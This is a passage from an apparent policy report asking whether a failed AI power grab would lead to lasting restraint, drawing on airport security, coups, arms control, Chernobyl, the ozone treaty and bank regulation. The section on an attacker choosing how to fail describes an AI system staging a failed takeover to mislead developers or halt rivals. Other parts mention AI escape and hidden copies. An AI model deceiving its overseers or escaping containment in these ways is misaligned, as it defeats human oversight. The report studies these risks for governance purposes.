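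The rules have lasted much longer than most pandemic budgets. The United States ended compulsory shoe removal on 8 July 2025, after almost 19 years. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, credited better screening technology. Officers can still ask some travellers to take their shoes off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

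The American limit of 3.4 ounces on most liquids was still in force in September 2026, 20 years after the plot (CBS News, *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*, 2026). The European Union has let airports with approved scanners allow up to two litres since July 2025 (ACI EUROPE, *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership*, 2025), and Heathrow has made the same change (Business Travel News Europe, *London Heathrow ends 100ml liquid limit on cabin bags*). The liquid limit and the shoe rule both seem to have depended on technology more than on public fear. An official who dropped either rule too early would also have been blamed for the next bomb, while keeping it delayed each passenger by a few minutes.

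All three measures were narrow fixes, and attackers kept finding methods they did not cover. In October 2010 security services found suspicious devices made from printer cartridges in air cargo, and the TSA tightened its cargo rules. But Sheldon Jacobson, an engineer whose research contributed to the TSA's screening of pre-approved travellers, argues that attackers can get past any one layer of security but many layers together are hard to beat. No one can know how many plots the rules deterred.

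### Why the liquids plot changed more than Bojinka

In both the 1995 Bojinka plot and the 2006 liquids plot, terrorists planned to smuggle liquid explosives onto several airliners bound for the United States, and the authorities stopped them before the main attack. Yet the FAA responded to Bojinka with measures for one region, while the liquids plot changed what passengers could carry on flights across much of the world.

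The attacks of September 2001 are the most obvious reason. Before then, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the 9/11 Commission calls the effort against them "modest". By 2006, everyone knew what a successful attack on airliners looked like, and no official wanted to be blamed for ignoring a warning of another.

Who paid for screening and who ran it also mattered. In 1995 the airlines paid private contractors to do the screening, so stricter rules raised the airlines' costs. In 2006 the TSA ran the checkpoints and could change the procedure overnight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in 1995 the FAA already had the power to issue binding security orders and used it in Asia.

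Hostile intent was therefore not enough to make a failed attack change much. A first failed AI power grab, with no successful one before it, would be more like the Bojinka plot than the liquids plot.

The response to the plots also had a different target from the response to accidents. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its crashes, but nobody proposed limiting air travel after the shoe bomb, because the new rules were meant to let people keep flying. If the public came to see a rogue AI system as an enemy, the government might act faster but focus on protecting the AI industry and its customers from the system, rather than on restricting the industry that built it.

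### What dictators do after a failed coup

Coups resemble an AI power grab more closely than bombings do, because coup plotters want control. About half of all coup attempts fail. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) tracked the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet ministers in dictatorships between 1966 and 2016. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet compared with years without a coup attempt.

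After a failed coup, dictators were most likely to remove ministers who held senior posts or ran defence or diplomacy, especially if those ministers were new or outside the dictator's party. A loyal veteran with a minor portfolio was no more likely than usual to lose his job. A failed coup frightens the dictator, but it also reveals who his opponents are and leaves them too weak to resist.

Other political scientists have scored dictators from 0 to 1 on how far they gather power into their own hands. The score depends on factors such as whether the dictator personally controls the security forces, promotes officers for loyalty and decides who gets high office. The score rose by an average of 0.009 a year when there was no coup attempt, and by 0.06 when the dictator survived one. In the researchers' model, a typical score rose from about 0.37 at the time of the failed coup to 0.50 two years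 later.

Dictators who were already tightening their grip might have provoked the coups, but the scores had been falling slightly beforehand. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an effect in the first few years. Some research suggests that failed coups can push leaders to share power, though a closer look at African cases cast doubt on this.

### Turkey and South Korea

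On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters, and the coup collapsed by morning. The government suspended 2,745 judges the next day and soon declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. By decree, it dismissed more than 125,000 public employees, far more than could plausibly have joined the plot. In April 2017, a referendum narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years, so this was another old proposal that a scare helped to pass.

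In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. That July, the Assembly amended the martial law act to bar soldiers and police from its building without the speaker's permission.

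The two cases differed mainly in who survived. Turkey's president survived and used his victory to remove limits on himself, while South Korea's legislature and courts used theirs to limit what any later president could do. Yoon's opponents also gained, since their candidate won the presidency in June 2025, but the new law applies to the new president as well.

One test of whether a measure is a limit on power or a seizure of it is therefore whether it binds the people who adopt it. The survivors of a failed AI power grab would probably include the developer and its government. They could respond by putting the most capable models under the control of a few executives and officials, or by granting licences that only the largest companies could get. Either might reduce the chance of another attempt, but would also give those executives, officials or companies more power. A law that let independent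 inspectors halt any dangerous training run, including the government's own, would be closer to the South Korean response.

### A culprit that belongs to the company

An AI developer would own the system that had acted against it, whereas the officials who wrote the airport rules had no such tie to the bombers. The developer would probably also be earning money from the system and using similar methods to build the next one. Deleting the model would remove that system without changing the methods that produced it.

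Dictators are in a position more like a developer's, because they need an army even if some of its officers have just tried to overthrow them. They usually keep the army and put people they trust in charge. A developer might similarly retrain its model and watch it more closely. This could be a sensible precaution, but it would be a poor substitute for restraint if the developer kept building more capable models at the same speed.

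In South Korea, the Assembly and the court could act against the president because he did not control them. An AI company's board or safety team would seldom be as independent. An outside body would need the authority to stop the company and enough access to see what had happened.

### An attacker that can choose how to fail

Attackers also learn from failure. Garvey testified that in the weeks after the Manila discovery, the FAA and intelligence agencies watched terrorists change their targets as security improved. One turned back from an air cargo building when he saw the new measures. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, Yousef's uncle and fellow plotter, escaped arrest and later played a central part in the attacks of September 2001.

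Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI system might stage a failed takeover to teach people the wrong lesson. Suppose a developer trains a model with and without an extra written instruction to behave, and only the version without it tries to take over. The developer might conclude that the instruction works and rely on it with a more capable model, as the system intended. Alternatively, a system that had already copied itself to other servers might stage a failure so that alarmed governments would halt rival AI projects, giving it more time to prepare the real attempt.

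Lermen argues more broadly that other sciences seldom study things that understand the experiment, but a very capable AI system might predict what researchers would conclude from its behaviour and act accordingly.

This would make even a clear failure less reassuring. In the earlier example, a clear failure left only a 9% chance that containment was weak. If half of all attempts were instead staged to look like clear failures, weak containment would produce an apparent clear failure 55% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10), and strong containment 99% of the time. After seeing an apparent clear failure, people should put the chance that containment is weak at about 36% (0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.99)). A genuine attempt would then have an 18.5% chance of success, compared with 5.5% in the original example.

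Half is probably far too high for any system that exists now. Staging a failure is risky because the developer might delete the system or abandon the project. The system would also have to predict how people would react, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged even how an automated grader worked. At the other extreme, *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would win. Lermen's scenario requires a system in between that can plan an elaborate deception but can't yet take over.

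The possibility that a failure was staged is still a reason not to judge a safeguard by that attempt alone. The FAA had a covert team that posed as attackers to test airport security. Developers can similarly ask people, or models they have more reason to trust, to try to break their containment. A pause would also need to cover every developer and include a search for hidden copies of the system, so that a staged failure could not just remove the system's rivals.

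### More powerful AI as the defence

A government that felt threatened by a hostile AI system might respond by building a stronger system to defend itself, especially if the hostile one came from a rival country. AI policy was already turning towards defence during 2026. Building such a system would be preparedness rather than restraint, and unlike an airport body scanner, a highly capable defensive AI might attempt a power grab of its own.

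After failed coups in 1975 and 1980, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, created armed committees and guard units to balance the regular army. He survived another attempt in 1993 and stayed in power until 2011. He could fill sensitive posts with members of his own tribe and family, whose interests were tied to his. Nobody has an equally familiar way to choose a loyal AI system, and a new system trained by the same methods might share the faults of the one it was meant to guard against.

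The danger depends on the kind of AI used for defense. A narrow tool that spots intrusions, or an older model that checks the work of a newer one, adds little capability that an AI system could use to seize power. But such tools may not keep up with a much more capable attacker, and a government that feared this would have a strong reason to build more powerful AI.

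## When rival states have restrained themselves together

A government that builds more powerful AI to defend itself gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The sixth step of the hopeful argument is that a failed power grab would frighten rivals into holding back together instead. Hostile states have sometimes made agreements after a fright, even during the Cold War, but few of those agreements did much to limit the dangerous activity.

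### Why holding back is hard

Suppose two countries can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3 points. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores more by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

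A shared fright could change the scores. Suppose it convinces both governments that every country that races makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of 1.5 points to each of them. A country's own scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

Holding back is now the better choice if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A fright could also raise that estimate, if each government can see that the other is alarmed. But if only one government is frightened, the other has no reason to stop, so both will still race.

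A scare might also change only what leaders spend their time on. If two governments would both have gained from an agreement all along, the scare may get them to finish it.

Even two frightened governments need a way to check on each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections must reveal enough to prove a country is keeping its word, but not so much that they put it in danger. An inspector who counts a country's missiles, for instance, also learns where to target them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty with technology that has civilian uses, because states want to limit the weapons without giving up the civilian benefits.

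### After the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to nuclear war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Both men wrote about disarmament the same day. In a message quoted in the Office of the Historian's *239. Editorial Note*, Kennedy hoped for real progress "as we step back from danger".

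The first result was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that during the crisis the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one long message from Khrushchev. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* notes that both governments had proposed better communications between leaders earlier in 1962, but as part of sweeping disarmament plans. In December the United States suggested agreeing on such measures separately, and the two countries signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The United States used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements. The hotline made an accidental war less likely without requiring either country to give up any weapons.

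The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the demand for it to the 1950s, when radioactive fallout from tests alarmed people around the world. In 1954, fallout from an American explosion 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of the crew.

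The three countries had been negotiating since 1958 and had stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In 1962 the world's four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

The main dispute was over inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the open air, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States offered a ban that exempted underground tests and so would need no inspections, but the Soviet Union turned it down.

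The missile crisis brought the two sides closer, but not close enough for a complete test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests, and he accepted two or three inspections a year. Kennedy replied, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the United States had already lowered its demand from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. Neither would go much further, and by July 1963 Khrushchev was refusing even one. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position", the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. He accepted the limited ban instead, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days.

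It is hard to say how much of this was due to the crisis. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963, and that secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June improved the atmosphere. Both leaders also had reasons unrelated to Cuba for wanting a treaty. Voters feared fallout, Kennedy hoped to keep China from getting the bomb, and his chief negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese. The crisis probably hastened a deal that had been on offer for four years. The American arms control agency had done much of the preparation, and, according to the history website Not Even Past, its proposals became the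 basis of the treaty.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it in Moscow, which was a gain for public health. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The other nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive underground programme. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for further agreements by ending the most visible part of the arms race. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

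The crisis did not stop the arms race either, and fear made racing look more attractive to some officials on both sides. The Soviet Union had roughly 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 by 1986. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, reportedly told an American negotiator after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, came away more convinced of the need for American military strength.

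### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea. Captains steered across each other's bows, and pilots flew low over enemy decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing its entire crew.

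The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, the same month that one of its destroyers collided with a British aircraft carrier and two Soviet sailors died. In May 1972 the leaders of the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. It required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Officers from both navies were to meet every year to review complaints.

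John Lehman, the American navy secretary for much of the 1980s, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to be there. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines or limit the size of either navy.

At NASA, each safe return of the shuttle made the damage seem more normal. Repeated near misses at sea had the opposite effect, perhaps partly because every incident had a foreign witness with a grievance. Violations were also easy to detect, since the other side's ship was a few hundred yards away, and neither navy gained much from a collision. The agreement regulated how the navies behaved near each other and left their competition alone, so it avoided both the temptation to cheat and the need for inspectors.

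### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Fallout reached much of Europe. This was a disaster, not a near miss, but people often cite it as proof that a nuclear scare can produce treaties quickly.

The treaties did come quickly. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help.

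The IAEA deserves much of the credit. It had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers on its staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its enemies. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on warnings and mutual help in 1984 and 1985, which the drafters could work from.

Vaynman suggests another kind of explanation in a book on arms control between adversaries. She argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to reach agreements because it leaves them uncertain about each other. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power 13 months before the explosion and was promising more openness. Earlier Soviet leaders might have responded differently to the same accident.

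Neither convention made a country close a reactor or build a safer one. Governments gave up little by promising to warn their neighbours, and they got the same promise in return, so they hardly faced the restraint dilemma. The conventions count as preparedness under this report's definitions. Italy did abandon nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, but it acted alone. The main treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident most like a near miss, had led to no treaty. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which has the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

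### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much better example of coordinated restraint. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that promised research and co-operation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

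Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and governments later tightened it into a ban. Every country has now joined, and the world has phased out about 98% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1990.

The Protocol dealt directly with the restraint dilemma. It barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it harder for a country to profit from others' restraint. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Industry's position had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it came to support international limits. The United States had an unusually strong reason to act, because its officials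 estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost even if no other country joined.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the ozone hole's role in producing the Montreal Protocol, although it is the obvious scare to credit. Scientists had not yet proved what was causing the hole, so the negotiators largely left it out of their discussions. Firm evidence against CFCs came just after the signing and helped the campaign for a full ban. The hole surely increased public concern, but countries might well have agreed to some form of the Protocol without it.

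### Two lists of conditions

One comparison of past warning shots, written with AI agreements in mind, draws on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concludes that an event is more likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions:

- an institution with technical expertise already exists and can bring countries together;
- the cause of the event is clear;
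- the harm crosses borders;
- the main countries' political interests point the same way;
- a solution is ready to use.

These conditions are meant as a rough guide, not a way to predict what will happen. According to the comparison, AI probably would not meet them now, and progress will probably come mostly from narrow responses to smaller incidents.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, they argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible at present because the United States and China each put national advantage first, private companies hold most of the information, and international bodies can't enforce anything. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They call this a second-best route that will work only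 if people prepare for it.

The paper draws on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and COVID-19. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to very little international regulation because no institution had the authority or a plan. The paper concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if people agree on what the problem is, the crisis hurts all the major powers about equally, those powers already trust the experts in the field, and bodies for coordinating a response already exist.

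Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, covering another group of gases, that the United States had drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016. They also recommend a formal emergency role for national AI safety institutes, private channels between governments, and built-in ways to shut models down.

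The older cases give these lists some support, but they don't fit neatly. The table applies the first list to them.

| Event | Institution ready | Clear cause | Harm or danger crossed borders | Interests aligned | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Hotline and limited test ban |
| Incidents at sea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rules of conduct |
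| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duties to warn and ways to help |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Mostly | Nearly | Deep cuts, then a ban |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but weak | No | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement not yet in force |

The two navies restrained themselves without an international institution, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole. Chernobyl met every condition but still produced no limits on reactors. So the conditions may help countries reach an agreement without ensuring that it is restrictive.

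The lists also give little prominence to checking on rivals, although that issue shaped the test ban more than any other. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China could not accept outsiders examining its models, and they include verification among the tools to develop. But a draft treaty can't settle that problem by itself. The test-ban negotiators had proposals to consider for years and still could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

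Neither study has enough cases to show which conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the first study has only four main cases. Both studies chose famous events and judged the conditions after the outcome was known. The condition "interests aligned" is especially easy to see once countries have signed an agreement. None of the three cases in the Chatham House paper was a near miss. Near misses that stayed secret, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, could not have led to a treaty and are easy to leave out of a sample.

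### A failed power grab in one company

Suppose an American company's AI system tries to take lasting control of the company's computers and the staff stop it. The company would have the logs, so the cause would be fairly clear to it. The Chinese government would have only the company's or Washington's word for what happened, and officials in Beijing might suspect that the Americans were exaggerating to slow China down. If the system were Chinese, officials in Washington might have the same suspicion.

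The company could try to convince them by releasing the evidence. But anyone who read the logs could learn how capable the model was and how to get around its safeguards, so the American government might want to keep them secret. This is the same problem that inspections raise, and it would arise before anyone had proposed a limit.

The harm would also have stayed within one country. China could treat the event as one careless company's failure, or as a sign that its rival was in trouble and could be overtaken. A system that had spread copies of itself to servers in several countries would be harder to dismiss. Similar attempts in both rival countries at about the same time would also be harder to dismiss, because each government would have its own evidence that the danger was real. In the scoring example, neither government has a reason to stop until both are frightened.

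No AI agency has membership or experience comparable to the IAEA's. AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, because no safer kind of AI is nearly as useful as the most capable models, and a company would lose a lot by switching. People use the same models to write software, help doctors and plan military operations, so governments could not limit the dangerous uses as easily as they moved nuclear tests underground.

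The precedents make some agreements look more likely than others. Rivals could promise to warn each other when an AI system escapes, as they did for reactor accidents after Chernobyl. They could set up a direct line for these emergencies, which the United States and China were already discussing in 2026. They could also agree on rules for AI agents that enter each other's networks, as their navies agreed on how to behave at sea. All of these agreements would be worth having, and none would require anyone to build less powerful AI.

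Like the test ban, a limit on AI development would probably have to restrict something that rivals can see from outside. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land and electricity, but satellite photographs can't show what the computers inside are doing. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest investing in chips that report where and how people use them, and note that this technology does not yet exist at scale. If governments had it before a failed power grab, two newly frightened rivals could at least check whether the other had stopped, instead of having to decide whether to trust each other.

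## Whether the rules last: evidence from finance

The last step of the hopeful argument is that restraint lasts after the fear fades. Finance is a good place to test this because scares are frequent and regulators write many of the resulting rules as numbers, which makes any loosening easy to see.

### The fund that its creditors saved

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the rich. It bet mainly that gaps between the prices of similar assets would narrow. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to increase its profits. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, records that the fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital. In August, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors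 rushed into safe assets, and the gaps widened. By the end of the month, LTCM had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, so a further loss of about 2% on those assets would have wiped out its capital.

The fund also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. If it had defaulted, dozens of firms would have tried to sell similar assets at once. McDonough (1998), then head of the New York branch of America's central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), told Congress that this would have posed unacceptable risks to the economy. On 23 September the New York Fed brought the main creditors together, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Fed lent none of its own money (Fleming and Liu, *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*).

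The official report came out in April 1999, signed by the heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the two agencies that regulate securities and futures. It found that none of LTCM's investors or creditors had effectively checked what the fund was doing overall. It recommended that hedge funds publish more information, that lenders examine their customers more carefully, and that regulators get wider powers over the unregulated affiliates of securities firms. It did not recommend limiting how much hedge funds could borrow. According to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*, the report warned that direct regulation could drive the funds offshore. The report also observed that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time".

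Congress was already moving toward less regulation. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the futures regulator, had asked whether derivatives traded outside exchanges needed more rules. The Treasury, the Fed and the securities regulator all objected. In October, a month after the rescue, Congress barred her agency from writing any such rules for six months. The same working group that had studied LTCM then recommended exempting most of these derivatives from futures law, largely because doubts about the contracts' legality might send the business abroad. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted them in December 2000.

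The rescue didn't cause that law, but its success made the case against the law harder to argue. Taxpayers had paid nothing, share prices were back at record highs within about two months, and the creditors eventually recovered their money. People who believed that markets could regulate themselves could cite the rescue as an example, while critics could only describe a collapse that had not happened. The economist Kevin Dowd argued in 1999 that the Fed had exaggerated the danger and should not have intervened, and nobody could prove him wrong because nobody had seen what would have happened without the rescue.

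In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly failed because it had sold private derivatives that protected banks against losses on mortgage investments, and it could not meet its obligations. The government first lent it $85 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, later called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the crisis, though the commission's Republican members did not sign that report.

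### Why trading halts have survived

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. A presidential task force recommended automatic trading halts, often called circuit breakers, and exchanges introduced them a year later. A halt gives buyers time to look for bargains and everyone time to find out whether real news explains the fall.

The market-wide halts did not take effect during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because by then they required a drop of 10% and the Dow fell about 9%, or nearly 1,000 points. It recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares traded for a penny, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Within weeks, regulators approved pauses for individual shares, and they later lowered the threshold for market-wide halts.

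The system now covers both the whole market and single shares. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. For a single share, computers set a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

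Market-wide trading halts took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and the regulator made the rules behind them permanent in 2022. Pauses in trading individual shares have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses made it harder to price the funds that held those shares, and exchanges had to adjust the rules.

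American exchanges could accept trading halts because the halts cost them so little. An exchange loses a few minutes of business every few years, and it doesn't lose customers to its rivals because they have to stop too. No official has to take the blame for closing the market, because trading stops automatically at a preset threshold. But the halts are only a partial fix, since traders can still use the same high-speed methods and borrow as much as before. A more expensive response to the flash crash was harder to carry out. In 2012 the securities regulator required exchanges to build a database of every order, so that investigators could reconstruct the next crash quickly. The project ran years late, and firms went to court over who should pay.

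A small fix can still fail if it is badly designed. China introduced trading halts in January 2016, with thresholds of only 5% and 7%. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made a halt more likely. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator abandoned the scheme.

### Dodd-Frank and the $50 billion threshold

The 2008 crisis was a disaster in which more than eight million Americans lost their jobs, so it should have produced more durable rules than LTCM did. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 put every bank with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The act also reversed much of the 2000 law by requiring most standard derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both.

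Medium-sized banks began lobbying to raise the $50 billion threshold. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), told a Senate committee that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. The banks had a reasonable case, because a bank with $60 billion in assets is a very different business from one with $2 trillion, and a fixed dollar threshold covers more banks as the economy grows. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, agreed that the threshold was too low. He later joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB.

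In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it loosened many of those rules too, under a policy it called "tailoring".

Economic growth can't justify most of that increase. The American economy grew by about 37% from 2010 to 2018, before adjusting for inflation, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have been about $69 billion in 2018 and just under $80 billion by the end of 2021. SVB had more than $200 billion in assets by then, far above that threshold.

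### What the loosening had to do with SVB

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed more capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that, according to senators on the Senate Banking Committee. Regulators closed it on 10 March and guaranteed all the deposits.

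Seven weeks later, the Fed published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also concluded that the loosening had hindered supervision by lowering standards and encouraging staff to be less assertive. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks (Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). The review estimated that under the old rules, SVB would have had about 17% fewer easily sold assets than it needed in February 2023. The loosening had also let SVB leave some bond losses out of its capital figures.

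Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's job in 2025, had voted for the 2019 changes. She commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. According to Liezel Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), Bowman said the loosening had not caused the delays in supervision. Supervisors knew of the bank's weaknesses, or should have known, by March 2022, but examiners believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* adds that supervisors had sent the bank 54 formal findings since 2019, but none required it to address its main financial risks.

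Critics doubt that Starling was independent. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that the firm seemed to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the 2019 changes. The Fed held back the full report when Bowman announced the findings in September, and the assessment available by mid-October was still preliminary. But Barr also had a stake in the answer, because he wanted stricter rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* notes that his review was internal, quick and limited in scope.

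The two reviews partly answer different questions, since Starling's finding is about why supervisors were slow. Rules on capital and easily sold assets apply even when supervisors don't act, so they matter more when supervisors are timid. But stricter rules might not have saved SVB. The Fed's stress tests at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, which would have made SVB's bonds look safer, and hardly any bank could survive losing a quarter of its deposits in a day. The loosening probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but the evidence doesn't show that the old rules would have prevented it.

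That uncertainty protects the people who loosen rules from blame. When a failure finally comes, it will have several causes, and the officials who investigate it may have voted on those rules. If a government relaxed limits on AI years after a failed power grab and something then went wrong, the government could probably blame a careless developer or a slow inspector, and it might be partly right.

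### The rules proposed after SVB

In July 2023 Barr and other regulators proposed raising the capital that large banks must hold by about 16% overall. Capital is the money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. Much of the proposal came from a 2017 international agreement, so this was again an older plan that a scare had helped advance. It would also have made banks of SVB's size count their losses on bonds. The banks ran advertisements warning that loans would become more expensive. In 2024 Barr put forward a weaker version, with a 9% increase for the largest banks, but regulators never adopted it.

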